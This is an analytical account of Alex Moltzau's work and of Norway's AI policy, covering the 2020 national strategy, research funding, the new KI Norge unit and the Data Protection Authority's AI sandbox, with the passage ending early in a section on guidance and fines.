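# Alex Moltzau on Norwegian and Nordic national AI strategies

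## Alex Moltzau and Norway's 2020 AI strategy

Alex Moltzau is a Norwegian adviser on artificial intelligence policy. He has worked at the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium (NORA), a collaboration of universities, university colleges and research institutes. He has also worked at the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps implement the EU's AI law, and at KI Norge, the national AI unit that the Norwegian government is setting up inside its Digitalisation Agency, Digdir. This account draws on a submission he wrote to the government, an interview, official profiles of him and government documents. It leaves out his blog, where he published a long run of daily articles on AI.

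At NORA he led the coordinating work on policy and ethics. According to the OECD's *Alex Moltzau*, a profile from those years, he mapped Norway's AI research labs and projects, as well as AI projects in government. He has master's degrees in social data science and in AI for public services. His thesis for the second degree was about how public bodies might use model cards, short documents that describe what an AI model is for and how well it works.

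He then went to Brussels on loan from Norway's digitalisation ministry and joined the AI Office on the day it opened, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Policy Fellowship for Alex Moltzau*. There he led work on regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority guides selected projects on how the law applies during development. He also gathered signatories for the AI Pact, in which companies promise to meet parts of the EU AI Act early. Norway is incorporating the 2024 Act into its own law through the European Economic Area.

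His present job is harder to date. *Alex Moltzau*, an undated profile from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, where he is a policy fellow, describes him as back in Norway and helping to set up KI Norge, where he works on national computing capacity for AI. He was still at the AI Office in the spring of 2025, when GCE Ocean's *Is your business ready for EU's new AI Act* advertised him as a speaker from there. Kragh (2026), in *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use*, named Hans Christian Holte as KI Norge's director.

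### The strategy of January 2020

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets a country's aims and measures for developing, using and regulating AI. It is not a law, so Norwegian ministries still need parliament to approve funding each year and to change statutes. A promise in a strategy is therefore most useful when it comes with funding and someone responsible for carrying it out.

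The Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation published the country's first AI strategy, the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2020. Nikolai Astrup, the Minister of Digitalisation in Erna Solberg's Conservative-led government, signed the foreword and thanked the researchers, companies, unions and employers who had sent him their views. The strategy covers the private and public civilian sectors but not defence. The ministry set no end date because AI keeps changing, and it expected to evaluate and adjust the strategy "at appropriate intervals".

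NORA appears in the strategy only in a fact box that lists its nine member institutions at the time. The ministry gave NORA no task. No public record links Moltzau to the drafting.

The ministry defined AI as systems that perceive their environment, interpret the information and decide on the best action to reach a given goal, a definition it took from an expert group appointed by the European Commission. It meant the definition to cover narrow systems, any future general intelligence, and some programs that only follow hand-written rules, if the rules are complex enough.

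Under the strategy, Norway was to invest in areas where it already had an advantage, but the list of areas varies by chapter. The introduction lists health, seas and oceans, public administration, energy and mobility. The chapter on innovation drops mobility and adds oil and gas, and the one on research adds the environment and civil protection. Health, the sea, energy and the public sector are in all three lists. The strategy's argument for specializing was that a small country cannot build first-rate expertise across the whole field, so it should know enough to use what others invent and try to lead in a few applications. That is sensible enough, but the three lists together cover so much of the Norwegian economy that they rule out little.

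The public sector already had some results from machine learning. In 2018 the State Educational Loan Fund checked the residence information of 25,000 students, 15,000 picked by a machine-learning system and 10,000 drawn at random as a control group. The system's selection was twice as effective at finding students who had not documented what they had reported. In the same chapter, the ministry warned that an agency that lets an algorithm choose whom to check has to weigh the consequences for people who are wrongly picked out.

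**Ethics.** The seven ethical principles also came from the Commission's expert group. AI should:

- respect human autonomy and control;
- be safe and technically robust;
- take privacy and data protection into account;
- be transparent;
- facilitate inclusion, diversity and equal treatment;
- benefit society and the environment;
- be accountable, which includes being open to audit.

The ministry conceded that a system may not be able to satisfy all seven at once. In that case, developers should explain and document the trade-off. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, they should not go ahead with the system in its current form.

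The strategy contains one such conflict. Its first principle gives people a right not to be subject to automated processing when the decision significantly affects them, yet the ministry also wanted laws suited to fully automated case handling, with fewer provisions that call for discretion. A law commission had suggested a compromise in which agencies could automate low-impact decisions freely but would need specific authority in regulations to automate others. Norwegian agencies must also give reasons for decisions about individuals. Every automated case system then in use could do this because it followed explicit rules, but a machine learning system might not be able to. The ministry promised transparency requirements for new systems and left the checking to existing supervisory authorities.

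The ministry preferred that companies share data voluntarily and reserved mandatory sharing for cases of public interest. The law was a more immediate obstacle in health care. A hospital could get an exemption from confidentiality to use patient records in research, but there was no clear legal basis for using one patient's data to treat another without consent. This becomes a problem when an AI tool moves from research into clinical use, because using the tool also means using the research patients' data. The health ministry was considering amendments.

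The strategy has a separate section on language, because speech recognition and text analysis need a lot of material in both written forms of Norwegian, in dialects and in the Sami languages. The National Library already ran a language bank, Språkbanken, and the government would recommend that public bodies deposit their texts there. The government left most of the Sami language issues to a later white paper, a policy report to parliament.

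A state-owned company, UNINETT Sigma2, bought and ran the national supercomputers. The ministry acknowledged that these were too small for fields such as astrophysics and marine research, and that international centres could have up to 100 times their capacity. In response, it said it would "consider" staying in EuroHPC, the European partnership that builds shared supercomputers.

The ministry doubted that a single sandbox for AI made sense, because AI products fall under many different laws and regulators. It proposed one for data protection, under the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, Datatilsynet, and cited a similar trial at the British data protection regulator. Companies would learn what the rules required, and the authority would see new technology early enough to write guidance on it.

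### Commitments and intentions

The strategy contains ten lists headed "The Government will", with 51 items in total. No item includes a sum of money. The closest to a budget is a promise to complete an existing plan for more technology research. The figures elsewhere in the text, such as those for research funding, describe money the government had already allocated. Six items begin with "consider", and five are promises of another white paper.

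Some of the promises did have an owner, named in the list or the surrounding text. The table lists examples of these beside statements of intent from the same field.

| Field | Commitment with a named body | Statement of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A resource centre for data sharing, in Digdir | Consider where the public interest may require companies to share data |
| Language | Public-sector texts to go to Språkbanken at the National Library | A white paper on language |
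| Regulation | A data protection sandbox, under Datatilsynet | Be receptive to requests for more sandboxes |
| Computing | None that was new | Consider further participation in EuroHPC |
| Research and skills | A free online AI course in Norwegian, through the Norwegian University of Science and Technology | An initiative for research with private companies, on a Swedish model |
| Public administration | Guidance on responsible AI, from Digdir with Datatilsynet | Requirements for transparency and accountability in new systems |
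| Ethics | None | Expect supervisory authorities to have the competence to oversee AI |

Promises tended to be kept when a specific body was responsible for them. Datatilsynet's sandbox began in 2020. Digdir got its data-sharing centre in 2021, according to the Norwegian Government's *We will increase our efforts in prioritised areas*, the data and AI chapter of a later digitalisation strategy. Digdir's guidance on AI is based on the seven principles. But giving a body responsibility did not guarantee success. In 2023 the National Audit Office investigated how public bodies share and reuse data, and found national governance and coordination inadequate.

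The table has no row for AI policy as a whole. The strategy divided the work among ministries and agencies and put none of them in charge of coordinating it.

### How the strategy aged

Moltzau raised that matter when the government was collecting views for its next digitalisation strategy. He wrote *Innspill fra Alex Moltzau til Digitaliseringsstrategien* ("Input from Alex Moltzau to the Digitalisation Strategy") as a private person. It is undated but probably from around 30 November 2023, the date on another submission to the same consultation, the Senter for langsiktig politikk's *Innspill til ny nasjonal digitaliseringsstrategi* (2023). Moltzau recommended only one thing, a national coordinating unit for AI in the public sector. He also reported that he had worked with Digdir on a public overview of government AI projects, and that the quality of its data was falling fast.

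Moltzau did not mention the 2020 strategy in the submission, so his proposal does not show what he thought of it, even if the unit he asked for would fill a gap the strategy had left.

Open criticism came in *Neste steg for kunstig intelligens* (2023) ("Next step for artificial intelligence") from the Conservative Party (Høyre), which had led the government behind the strategy but was by then in opposition. An expert committee of 17, including four members of parliament, delivered a note in October 2023, and the party turned it into policy. The proposals are therefore Høyre's and may not match each expert's views.

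Høyre complained that no government had produced a new strategy in three and a half years, though the technology had advanced a long way in that time, above all in the last year. It did not call the 2020 strategy a failure. ChatGPT had come out in the autumn of 2022. The 2020 strategy mentions deepfakes and text generation, but gives little more than a definition of the latter.

The party also relayed a criticism that the definition of AI was too broad and included systems that are not machines. The EU had meanwhile turned to the OECD's definition for the AI Act, in which AI is always machine-based but may pursue implicit as well as explicit objectives. A loose definition does little harm in a document that mostly encourages people, but a law has to specify which systems it covers.

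On ethics, Høyre worried that so many organisations had issued principles that a developer could choose the convenient ones and ignore the rest. It proposed a shorter list of five, from researchers at Oxford. Its practical proposals were more substantial. Automated government decisions that significantly affect people should be explainable and open to review, with a human to appeal to. An independent advisory body should follow the technology, and might later become a regulator of algorithms with legal powers. Høyre also wanted a "digital lovvask", a clean-up of the statutes. In 2020 the government had promised to look for rules that hindered AI, and the party now also wanted to find where rules were missing.

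Use of AI was still low. According to figures for 2023 that Høyre cited, 0.4 per cent of public bodies used AI to a great extent, as did 5 per cent of companies surveyed by the Confederation of Norwegian Enterprise.

### The 2024–2030 digitalisation strategy

The next government, led by Labour, made AI one of five priority areas in its general digitalisation strategy for 2024–2030. It changed the goals of the 2020 strategy but kept the seven ethical principles, which it wrote "still apply".

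One was the government's target for 80 per cent of its agencies to have adopted AI in 2025 and all of them by 2030. The 2020 strategy has no target of this kind. A target with a date lets outsiders check whether the government met it, but this one measures only adoption. An agency that uses AI for one trivial task could count the same as one that has rebuilt a service around it, and the target does not measure whether services improved. The 80 per cent is also not comparable with Høyre's 0.4 per cent, which counted only heavy users.

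The other change was a national infrastructure for AI, combining computing power with language models adapted to Norwegian, Sami and Norwegian society. In 2020 the ministry had treated language data as a matter for the National Library and supercomputers as a separate matter for researchers. Large language models linked the two because training one takes a great deal of both. The Research Council of Norway had found that the need for specialised computing power was far outpacing supply, and the government asked it to work out how much the country would require. In a 2025 committee report from Stortinget, Norway's parliament, the Labour and Centre Party members described the infrastructure as already under way, with a unit at the National Library to develop and maintain the language models.

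Later statements read more like a progress report than a new direction. The Norwegian Government's *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*, a speech to companies from the two countries, lists work done or under way: six AI research centres, a supercomputer called Olivia with 17 times the previous capacity, and a first national language model. The speaker said the remaining difficulty was competence, "not technology, not regulation". By contrast, in a 2019 survey quoted in the 2020 strategy, more than half of public agencies named organisational culture, legal questions, and data protection and security as major challenges. Lack of competence was also a challenge. KI Norge is meant to help with competence by offering guidance and its own sandbox. The Centre for Science and Policy lists computing capacity, which the 2020 strategy only undertook to "consider", as Moltzau's part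 of the unit's work.

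## Research funding and a national AI unit

NORA, the research consortium where Moltzau worked before he went to Brussels, has no authority over public agencies, so its policy work has consisted of collecting information, giving advice and building contacts abroad.

*Developing and leveraging AI*, the research chapter of the Norwegian Government's 2020 strategy, lists the nine institutions that made up NORA when it began in 2018: the universities of Agder, Bergen, Oslo and Stavanger, the Arctic University of Norway, OsloMet, the Norwegian University of Life Sciences, and the research organisations NORCE and Simula. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) was not among them, although it and the University of Oslo produced most of the country's master's graduates in AI. A year after the launch, the nine agreed on a common strategy, according to Simula's *NORA's 9 institutions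 have joined forces on AI with a new strategy*.

By the autumn of 2023 NORA had eight universities, three university colleges and five research institutes, according to MetaDAMA's *Norway & AI*, the notes to a podcast interview with Moltzau for people who work in data management. The notes also list NORA's international work, including exchanges for doctoral students, contributions to the OECD and help in shaping agreements between countries.

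One such agreement, between the US Department of Energy and Norway's Ministry of Education and Research, covered AI. According to the Centre for Science and Policy, Moltzau contributed to the process behind it and sat on the ministry's committee for managing the cooperation.

It is hard to tell how much influence NORA had on the government. The research minister recalled in a speech that NORA joined a Norwegian delegation to Canada in March 2026 (Aasland, 2026, *Tale på NORA årskonferanse for 2026*). She also called NORA "a go-to for the government", but the trip is probably better evidence than this praise, which she gave at NORA's own annual conference.

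### The overview of public AI projects

NORA and Digdir built a public overview of AI projects in the public sector, which Moltzau said he had worked on. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector*, a chapter of a review of digital government in Norway, analysed the version from March 2023. That version listed 178 projects from 58 organisations, and 12 of those organisations accounted for 60 per cent of the projects. The National Library, the postal service and Oslo's public transport company had 13 each. Nearly a third of all projects were in health and care.

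At least 100 of the projects were developing their own models. The OECD concluded that public bodies were acting more as developers of AI than as mere users, though 58 entries had no information on this point.

The larger gap was in the status column, which was blank for 139 of the 178 projects. Only 14 projects were listed as implemented and eight as ended. An agency with a similar problem could find out who else had worked on it, but usually could not tell whether their project was still running.

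### The AI billion

The Norwegian state was already paying for AI research when it published the 2020 strategy. In 2018 the government gave the Research Council of Norway NOK 9.9 billion, of which about NOK 1.4 billion went to information and communication technology (ICT). AI was one of several priorities in the council's ICT initiative, IKTPLUSS, and had no programme of its own.

AI research still grew quickly. The council's annual spending on AI, robotics and big data rose from about NOK 150 million in 2015 to almost NOK 400 million in 2019. The five-year total was about NOK 1.3 billion, including almost NOK 400 million for research infrastructure and more than NOK 240 million for innovation projects in industry.

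In the autumn of 2023 the prime minister announced that the government would spend NOK 1 billion on AI research over five years, soon called the AI billion. This averages NOK 200 million a year, about half of what the council had spent on AI, robotics and big data in 2019. The comparison is rough because the older category is wider, but it suggests that the main change was earmarking money for AI. The OECD described the billion as financed within the framework of the Ministry of Education and Research, so it is unclear how much of it was new money.

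The government divided the research into three tracks, listed in UiB's *Nasjonal satsing på kunstig intelligens (KI-milliarden)* (2024), a set of slides from the University of Bergen:

- the consequences of AI and other digital technology for society, from democracy to art;
- digital technologies as a research field, including digital security, new sensors and quantum technology as well as AI;
- the use of digital technologies for innovation in companies, the public sector and research itself.

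Forskningsrådet's advisers cautioned in *1. notat fra rådgivende ekspertgruppe for KI-satsingen* ("First note from the advisory expert group for the AI initiative") that a billion kroner alone would do little to solve all the problems involved. They thought it could set a direction for other research projects and policy measures to follow.

The council chose to spend the money on a few large centres, in line with the 2020 strategy's preference for concentrating funds on strong research groups. Forskningsrådet's *Research Centres for Artificial Intelligence (AI Centres)* sets out a plan for four to six centres, each lasting five years and receiving between NOK 75 million and NOK 200 million. Each centre had to work on at least two of the three tracks and combine technology with the social sciences or humanities. It also needed partners outside research and at least one research group abroad.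 Small and medium-sized companies could have up to half their costs covered, while large companies had to cover all of their own.

The competition had two rounds. Applicants submitted outlines by June 2024, and the council published a list of them so that groups with similar ideas could join forces. Full applications were due in January 2025. The council would not pay for major equipment or infrastructure, so applicants had to show how they would get access to computing power by other means.

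The result was the six national centres that the government now counts among its achievements. Aasland put their funding at NOK 1.3 billion but gave no breakdown. Six centres funded at the call's maximum would have cost NOK 1.2 billion, so either the council exceeded its own limit or her figure includes other money.

Moltzau's part in this is less well documented. The Centre for Science and Policy credits him with helping to initiate the AI billion "through active policy work across the AI community and government", and with helping to start the health policy work that led to the national plan for AI in health care services. Both claims come from the centre's profile of him as one of its own fellows. Neither the call nor Aasland's speech names him, but this is weak evidence against the claims because such documents rarely name advisers. The profile does not describe what he did or whom he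 persuaded, so it is not enough to judge how much difference he made.

In the podcast interview, recorded soon after the announcement, Moltzau also discussed what else the state should pay for. MetaDAMA's notes summarise this part as questions about whether language is important infrastructure for society and which public goods Norway needs to invest in. The government later partly answered these when it made Norwegian and Sami language models part of its planned national AI infrastructure. On regulation, Moltzau thought it was a misconception that AI lacked rules, since existing laws already applied to it, but he wanted mechanisms to keep the cost of compliance down. The notes also include the question of what mechanisms the government would build to handle AI.

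### Moltzau's submission

Moltzau gave his own answer in his submission on the digitalisation strategy, probably a few weeks later. His premise was that a national digitalisation strategy has to provide for active management of AI across the state. He wrote that the government would also have to keep track of the technology and involve citizens in discussions of how it affects their daily lives. He wanted the coordinating unit set up immediately, and said he had limited himself to this one recommendation for simplicity.

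His first reason for a national unit was that it could support AI projects and help them learn from one another. He argued that responsibility for AI takes teamwork. He praised Digdir's existing professional forum for AI, so his proposal had something to build on.

The second reason was that the data quality of the project overview would keep falling unless someone worked on it more actively. The OECD's figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. Most entries were incomplete in March 2023, which could mean that the information had gone out of date or that no one had ever supplied it. Fixing either problem would take staff time.

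Third, Moltzau wanted public bodies to share algorithms the way they share data. His example was Hugging Face, an online platform where developers had by then published 417,435 AI models, by his count. He argued that if the state claims to work for transparency, it must at least try to create a culture of sharing and a public discussion of how people make decisions together with algorithms.

His one condition was that the unit could not be responsible for issuing fines while also helping projects. He gave no reason, but a plausible one is that agencies unsure whether their projects are legal most need advice, and they will hesitate to show those projects to a unit that can fine them.

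The short submission does not discuss the unit's budget, staff, legal powers or place in government. Moltzau cited the Office for AI in Britain and AI.gov in the United States as models, describing both as actively working to get an overview and coordinate. By early 2024 the British government had absorbed the Office for AI into its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AI.gov was a White House website presenting federal work on AI, and the Trump administration relaunched it in 2025 to promote its AI Action Plan.

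Like Moltzau, the think tank Langsiktig asked for a central body in the same consultation, proposing to turn Digdir into an "AI hub". Its reasons were partly different, as it also worried that AI systems might become very capable before anyone knew how to make them safe.

### KI Norge compared with the proposal

The government announced KI Norge in March 2025 in *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025), by the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet). The ministry gave Digdir its instructions that June in an allocation letter, *Tildelingsbrev 2025* (2025). KI Norge formally launched in mid-June 2026, about two and a half years after Moltzau had asked for a unit "immediately".

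| | Moltzau's proposal | KI Norge |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Public sector | Public and private sectors |
| Learning | Support for projects and learning across them | Systematic collection of knowledge and exchange of experience |
| Project overview | More active upkeep | No specific task |
| Algorithms | Sharing on a par with data | No specific task |
| Citizens | Part of the discussion | A role in public debate, according to its director |
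| Fines | Separate from facilitation | Supervision of the AI Act led by Nkom |
| Budget | No figure | NOK 10 million in 2026 |

The closest match is on learning. The ministry called sharing experience across organisations an important task for KI Norge and made the unit a link between public bodies, companies and researchers. The need remained in the autumn of 2026, when Sommerfeldt (2026) wrote in *KI i offentlig sektor 2026* that public bodies greatly needed to learn from one another. He had helped start a conference for this purpose more than three years earlier, and in September he reported on the 2026 conference to KI Norge's director, Hans Christian Holte.

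The ministry did not directly address the other two reasons. Digdir has concluded that an up-to-date overview of digitalisation measures across the public sector is feasible, and the ministry has asked it to develop that work further. But the overview covers digitalisation in general, and the task belongs to Digdir as a whole. The ministry's instructions for KI Norge contain nothing on sharing algorithms.

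The government divided responsibility for fines in a way close to what Moltzau wanted. KI Norge promotes the use of AI and gives advice. The Norwegian Communications Authority, Nkom, coordinates supervision under the EU AI Act and is Norway's contact point with the EU. Datatilsynet enforces the GDPR, the data protection law that also applies in Norway, and Norsk akkreditering handles accreditation under the AI Act.

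The separation between guidance and enforcement is less clear in practice. Nkom also gives guidance on the AI Act, and the government expects Datatilsynet both to develop its guidance and to enforce the law effectively, according to Regjeringen's *2026 tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet*. All three bodies cooperate on the regulatory sandbox that KI Norge houses. Digdir also has a department that supervises the accessibility of websites and other digital services, and its budget has a line for coercive fines. That department is separate from KI Norge and enforces a different law, but an agency that asks KI Norge for help is still asking part of an organisation that can act against it over accessibility.

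The three bodies advising on AI also clearly risked giving different answers. The ministry asked them to work out the boundaries between their roles together, under Nkom's leadership, by November 2025. The following February, in the letter *Tildelingsbrev 2026* (2026), it instructed Digdir to work with the other two to build a single portal for national AI guidance. The ministry also acknowledged in the letter that the three authorities' tasks under new EU digital laws might partly overlap.

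The NOK 10 million for 2026 had to cover both staff and development costs. It was less than one per cent of Digdir's NOK 1.32 billion allocation. The ministry added a separate NOK 4.8 million for the sandbox. Holte told Kragh that the unit would not be large and would "work through others". He also planned to rely on academic research, including that of the new AI centres, so the AI billion may also support KI Norge's advice.

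Ruud (2026) reports in *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?* ("What should KI Norge have to show for itself in three years, Micaelsen?") that the government has proposed NOK 45.1 million for 2027. Most of the increase is NOK 30 million for AI safety, which would allow KI Norge to evaluate models and advise on their risks and suitable uses. This is a larger and more technical job than the coordination Moltzau described. Rognsvåg (2026) reports in *Vil bruke 120 millioner kr på KI-tiltak og ny helsechat* that the budget's wider package of AI measures totals NOK 120 million. It includes a health chat service and new national statistics on AI. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, rejected the suggestion that this was a puny sum.

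Ruud, who runs an AI company, did not object to the amount but could not see what it was supposed to improve. He noted that Holte has to get more organisations to use AI and also judge its risks. He asked whether the minister would count it as a success if ten municipalities decided not to buy a system on Holte's advice. Moltzau's condition does not cover this problem, because a unit with no power to fine anyone can still be reluctant to advise against AI if the government measures it by how many organisations adopt the technology.

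Ruud also suggested that if twenty municipalities are considering similar systems, one thorough study of a model's weakness could save the other nineteen the work and perhaps a bad purchase. This is roughly Moltzau's argument for learning across projects, with a way to check whether it has worked. The check is whether the advice arrived before the purchase and whether anyone changed their requirements because of it.

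None of this shows that the submission led to KI Norge. The ministry presented the unit as part of implementing the AI Act, which required a sandbox and national supervision in any case.

### Coordination and other obstacles

Moltzau recommended only a coordinating unit, implying that coordination was the most urgent need. The OECD gave coordination across government less prominence in its review, listing it as one of three remaining challenges for AI in the Norwegian public sector, along with transparency about algorithms and monitoring and evaluation.

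The OECD largely agreed with Moltzau on coordination. Each public body was free to develop AI as it saw fit, and the OECD suggested strengthening the ministry and Digdir so that they could support projects in priority areas, without losing the momentum this freedom had created. But it did not ask for a new unit, and noted that Norway had preferred to give existing agencies more responsibilities because this was cheaper and used their expertise.

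The OECD's 2023 scores also make it hard to argue that Norway had too few bodies involved. Norway scored 55 per cent overall on AI, against an average of 54. It received full marks for ethical oversight, legal enforcement and audits by the national audit office, and for guidance on procedures and training. It scored zero for technical guidance such as toolkits, for reporting frameworks such as impact assessments, and for internal auditing. Most OECD countries lacked these too, but the gaps stand out in Norway because the rest was in place. A coordinating unit could produce such tools, but so could an existing agency with the staff to do it.

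Moltzau's case is strongest on the project overview. The OECD recommended closer oversight of the government's whole portfolio of AI projects, which is not possible while the status of most projects is unknown. The OECD saw the overview as a first step towards a public register of algorithms like the Dutch one. Such a register would tell citizens which systems the state uses on them, whereas the sharing Moltzau proposed would let agencies reuse one another's models.

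More recent evidence points to problems with both coordination and skills. In a survey by the consultancy Ramboll, one in seven public bodies said they got good support on AI from national authorities to a large or very large extent. About seven in ten found the government's signals on AI clear and binding only to some extent or less. Respondents also named a lack of skills in their own organisations as a barrier to using AI safely. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Slik blir KI Norge*, when the then digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, launched KI Norge, she said it should help organisations that do not know whether they are allowed to use AI, do not know where to start or cannot afford consultants. For a small municipality in that position, having someone to call may help more than better coordination between ministries.

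## The Data Protection Authority's AI sandbox

Since 2021, Datatilsynet's regulatory sandbox has given a few organisations free guidance on data protection law that is far more detailed than a telephone call allows. The 2020 AI strategy proposed the sandbox, but Datatilsynet had started lobbying for one a few years earlier, partly inspired by a visit to England. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) traces this history using interviews with three Datatilsynet officials and the sandbox's published reports.

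The name suggests a place to test software, but Datatilsynet provides no test platform or other technical infrastructure. Participants mostly get meetings.

### From application to final report

In the first rounds, a project had to involve AI, benefit individuals or society, stand to gain from taking part and fall under Datatilsynet's authority. An internal committee interviewed every applicant. An outside group, with members from bodies such as Innovation Norway and the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud, helped judge the benefit to society, and Datatilsynet's management made the final choice. Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen (2023) of the consultancy Agenda Kaupang describe this procedure in *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* ("Evaluation of Datatilsynet's sandbox for artificial intelligence"), which Datatilsynet commissioned.

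Datatilsynet looked for questions whose answers other organisations could use. One official told Paul and Åm that the point was often "helping many by helping one", and that a question relevant to only one company should be handled through ordinary guidance instead.

Each participant agreed a plan with Datatilsynet, normally for three to six months with three to five workshops. A Datatilsynet employee managed the project at about half time, usually with two colleagues, such as a lawyer and a technologist. They could help with a data protection impact assessment, a structured review of the risks to the people whose data a system uses, or suggest ways to use less data. Datatilsynet then published a final report. Participants have to agree to publication to be admitted, so competitors can read the advice a company receives.

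Datatilsynet cannot exempt anyone from the GDPR. It has said it does not intend to take corrective action against participants while they are in the sandbox, but this is only a statement of intent and lapses when the project ends. The final report is not an approval. Participants may ignore the advice, and they remain responsible for following the law.

Several ministries funded the sandbox, which cost NOK 3 million in 2020, 9 million in 2021 and 9.2 million in 2022. Datatilsynet finished its tenth project around the end of 2022, so the average was roughly NOK 2 million per project, including setting up the sandbox and publicising the results. Stenstadvold and colleagues did not assess whether this was good value. The government made the sandbox permanent in 2023 and widened it from AI to privacy-friendly digitalisation.

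The first four rounds offered 13 places in total and drew 25, 21, 11 and 6 applications. A later round focused on generative AI. Paul and Åm count 16 projects by the end of 2024. Datatilsynet has since begun to admit projects continuously and has changed its reports so that findings come out sooner, according to its annual report, *Årsrapport for 2025*. It finished two projects in 2025 and had eight under way at the end of the year, including five joint projects with the Financial Supervisory Authority. Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects* lists four reports from that cooperation, all from February 2026.

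### Using a model and training one

NAV, the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration, took part in the first round. It wanted to use machine learning to predict which people on sick leave would need follow-up two months later. Its advisers could then make more accurate assessments and spare employers, people on sick leave and NAV itself unnecessary meetings. NAV asked whether this was lawful, and how it could profile people on sick leave fairly and openly.

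Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. A public agency usually finds it in the legislation that sets out its tasks. NAV needed a legal basis both for using the model and for building it. Datatilsynet concluded in the final report that NAV had a legal basis for using AI to support its decisions. Building the model was harder to justify, because a model learns from the records of many people, most of whom gain nothing from it. According to Paul and Åm, Datatilsynet found that NAV lacked a sufficient legal basis for processing data on the insured population to build the model.

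NAV got a clear account of its legal problem but did not get the tool. Datatilsynet could not solve the problem in a workshop, since the remedy was a clearer mandate in law. An official who worked on the case said the team would take up any legal barriers to innovation it met, for example by pressing the ministry for new legislation. Apparently nothing had come of this when Paul and Åm wrote, more than three years after the final report, which surprised the officials given NAV's size and political influence.

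Other projects ran into the same difficulty:

- The company Simplifai had built an assistant that records and archives public bodies' e-mail. Datatilsynet warned that a legal basis for using AI in archiving does not necessarily cover letting the algorithm keep learning from the messages.
- A consortium of university institutes and municipal bodies wanted to analyse how pupils use digital learning tools. Datatilsynet found the basis for training a model on pupils' data insufficient, and advised the consortium to seek one in a pending amendment to the Education Act.
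- The Norwegian Police University College was exploring PrevBOT, a tool for detecting the grooming of children in online chatrooms. Datatilsynet saw no sufficient basis in the Police Databases Act for training it on old criminal cases.

All four projects concerned public services, probably because the legislation was written for agencies that use data to handle cases and does not clearly cover training a model on closed cases.

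The hospital trust Helse Bergen brought a more finished product, a tool that identifies patients likely to be readmitted soon after discharge so that staff can give them extra follow-up. The project was meant to clarify whether this use was lawful and how the hospital could protect patients' rights. Because the tool was ready for use, participants could discuss specific ways to run it responsibly. The officials said they had learned from the hospital's detailed approach to the legal questions.

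The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) examined Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. The project team mapped 15 typical administrative processes and chose three to study: collecting information for white papers, writing meeting notes and handling cases by e-mail. Fifteen employees got the full version, which could read every document and e-mail they had access to. They had tidied their files carefully beforehand, but problems still came up. If a student wrote to ask for special exam arrangements because of an illness, Copilot would have access to that health information. It could also create new sensitive information, for instance by assessing people's feelings in a meeting.

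Datatilsynet recommended that organisations map the data they hold, assess the consequences for privacy and clearly limit what they use Copilot for. NTNU decided not to deploy it fully. This was arguably a good result for a sandbox, although it would count as a failure if success were measured by AI adoption.

### Whether guidance without a waiver is enough

Officials from other countries often ask Datatilsynet why a business would join a sandbox that offers no exemption from the rules and makes the findings public. Financial regulators, who invented the format, have let companies test products on a limited number of customers under close supervision. Datatilsynet put the fall from 25 applications to six down to less publicity and, in the third round, a narrower call, though the fall might suggest that Norwegian companies had started asking the same question. Datatilsynet's officials told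 Paul and Åm that they had not had trouble finding good projects.

Stenstadvold and colleagues interviewed six participants, who rated the benefits very highly. This is limited evidence, because the sample was small and all six had won a place and received free help. The evaluators' comparison with the alternatives is more useful. They thought other lawyers could probably have done some of the legal assessments, but that participants would have struggled to find elsewhere the same combination of a critical expert partner and contact with similar projects.

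A waiver would also have limited value, because it would only postpone a company's need to comply with the GDPR until its product left the sandbox.

A more serious weakness is that so few companies get in. Private applicants sent 41 of the first 63 applications, yet 13 of the 16 projects up to the end of 2024 had some connection with the public sector. Paul and Åm attribute this to the time and expertise that large public bodies can bring to a project. Most companies therefore have to rely on the final reports, and the evaluators were more critical of these. They wanted the reports to include enough technical detail for developers to apply the findings in their own work, as well as an index of questions that recur across projects. They also thought Datatilsynet took too long to approve its reports.

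The sandbox is relevant to Moltzau's wish, in his 2023 podcast interview, to keep compliance affordable. The notes from MetaDAMA do not record how he wanted to do this, but he thought Norway had started working on AI regulation earlier than most countries, and gave privacy as his example. If existing law already applies to AI, as he maintained, much of the cost of compliance comes from working out what that law requires of a new kind of system. The sandbox covers a good part of that cost for its participants, but it helps everyone else only as far as they can use its reports.

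### Capacity and coordination

Datatilsynet had 65 employees at the end of 2025, some of them part-time students. That year it received 5,532 new cases, up from 4,736, and complaints from private individuals doubled to 1,848. Part of the increase came from complaints written with the help of AI, which rose from four in May 2024 to 54 in May 2025. These complaints tend to cite many more or less relevant legal provisions in such general terms that caseworkers struggle to find out what happened.

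The sandbox has one full-time coordinator and borrows its other staff from the rest of the organisation. One official told Paul and Åm that the work sometimes meant leaving enforcement cases that the authority ought to pursue. Another said that once a project was finished, they were finished with it. The lack of capacity harms follow-up the most. For example, the NAV report identified a specific legal obstacle that somebody had to keep raising with the ministry after the project had ended.

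The sandbox had its own funding, so the evaluators were less worried about it taking resources from other departments than about a gap in technical expertise. Datatilsynet gave strong legal advice but needed more technologists, either on staff or hired for individual projects, to advise on methods that protect privacy by design. One such method is federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

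Datatilsynet has made more progress on coordination. In 2023 the evaluators asked it to cooperate more systematically with other public bodies. The following year it joined the Financial Supervisory Authority in inviting banks and insurers to explore how they could share data to fight economic crime. A bank that wants to warn another about a suspicious customer has to satisfy both data protection law and financial regulation, so advice from only one authority would have been of limited use. In one of these projects, the banking group Eika and the consultancy KPMG found that current law gives banks limited room to share data to combat money laundering.

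### Guidance from an authority that can fine

Moltzau's condition that fines and help should be kept apart applied to the coordinating unit he wanted the government to set up, not to Datatilsynet's sandbox. But Datatilsynet both issues fines and offers help, which makes it a useful test of whether one body can do both.

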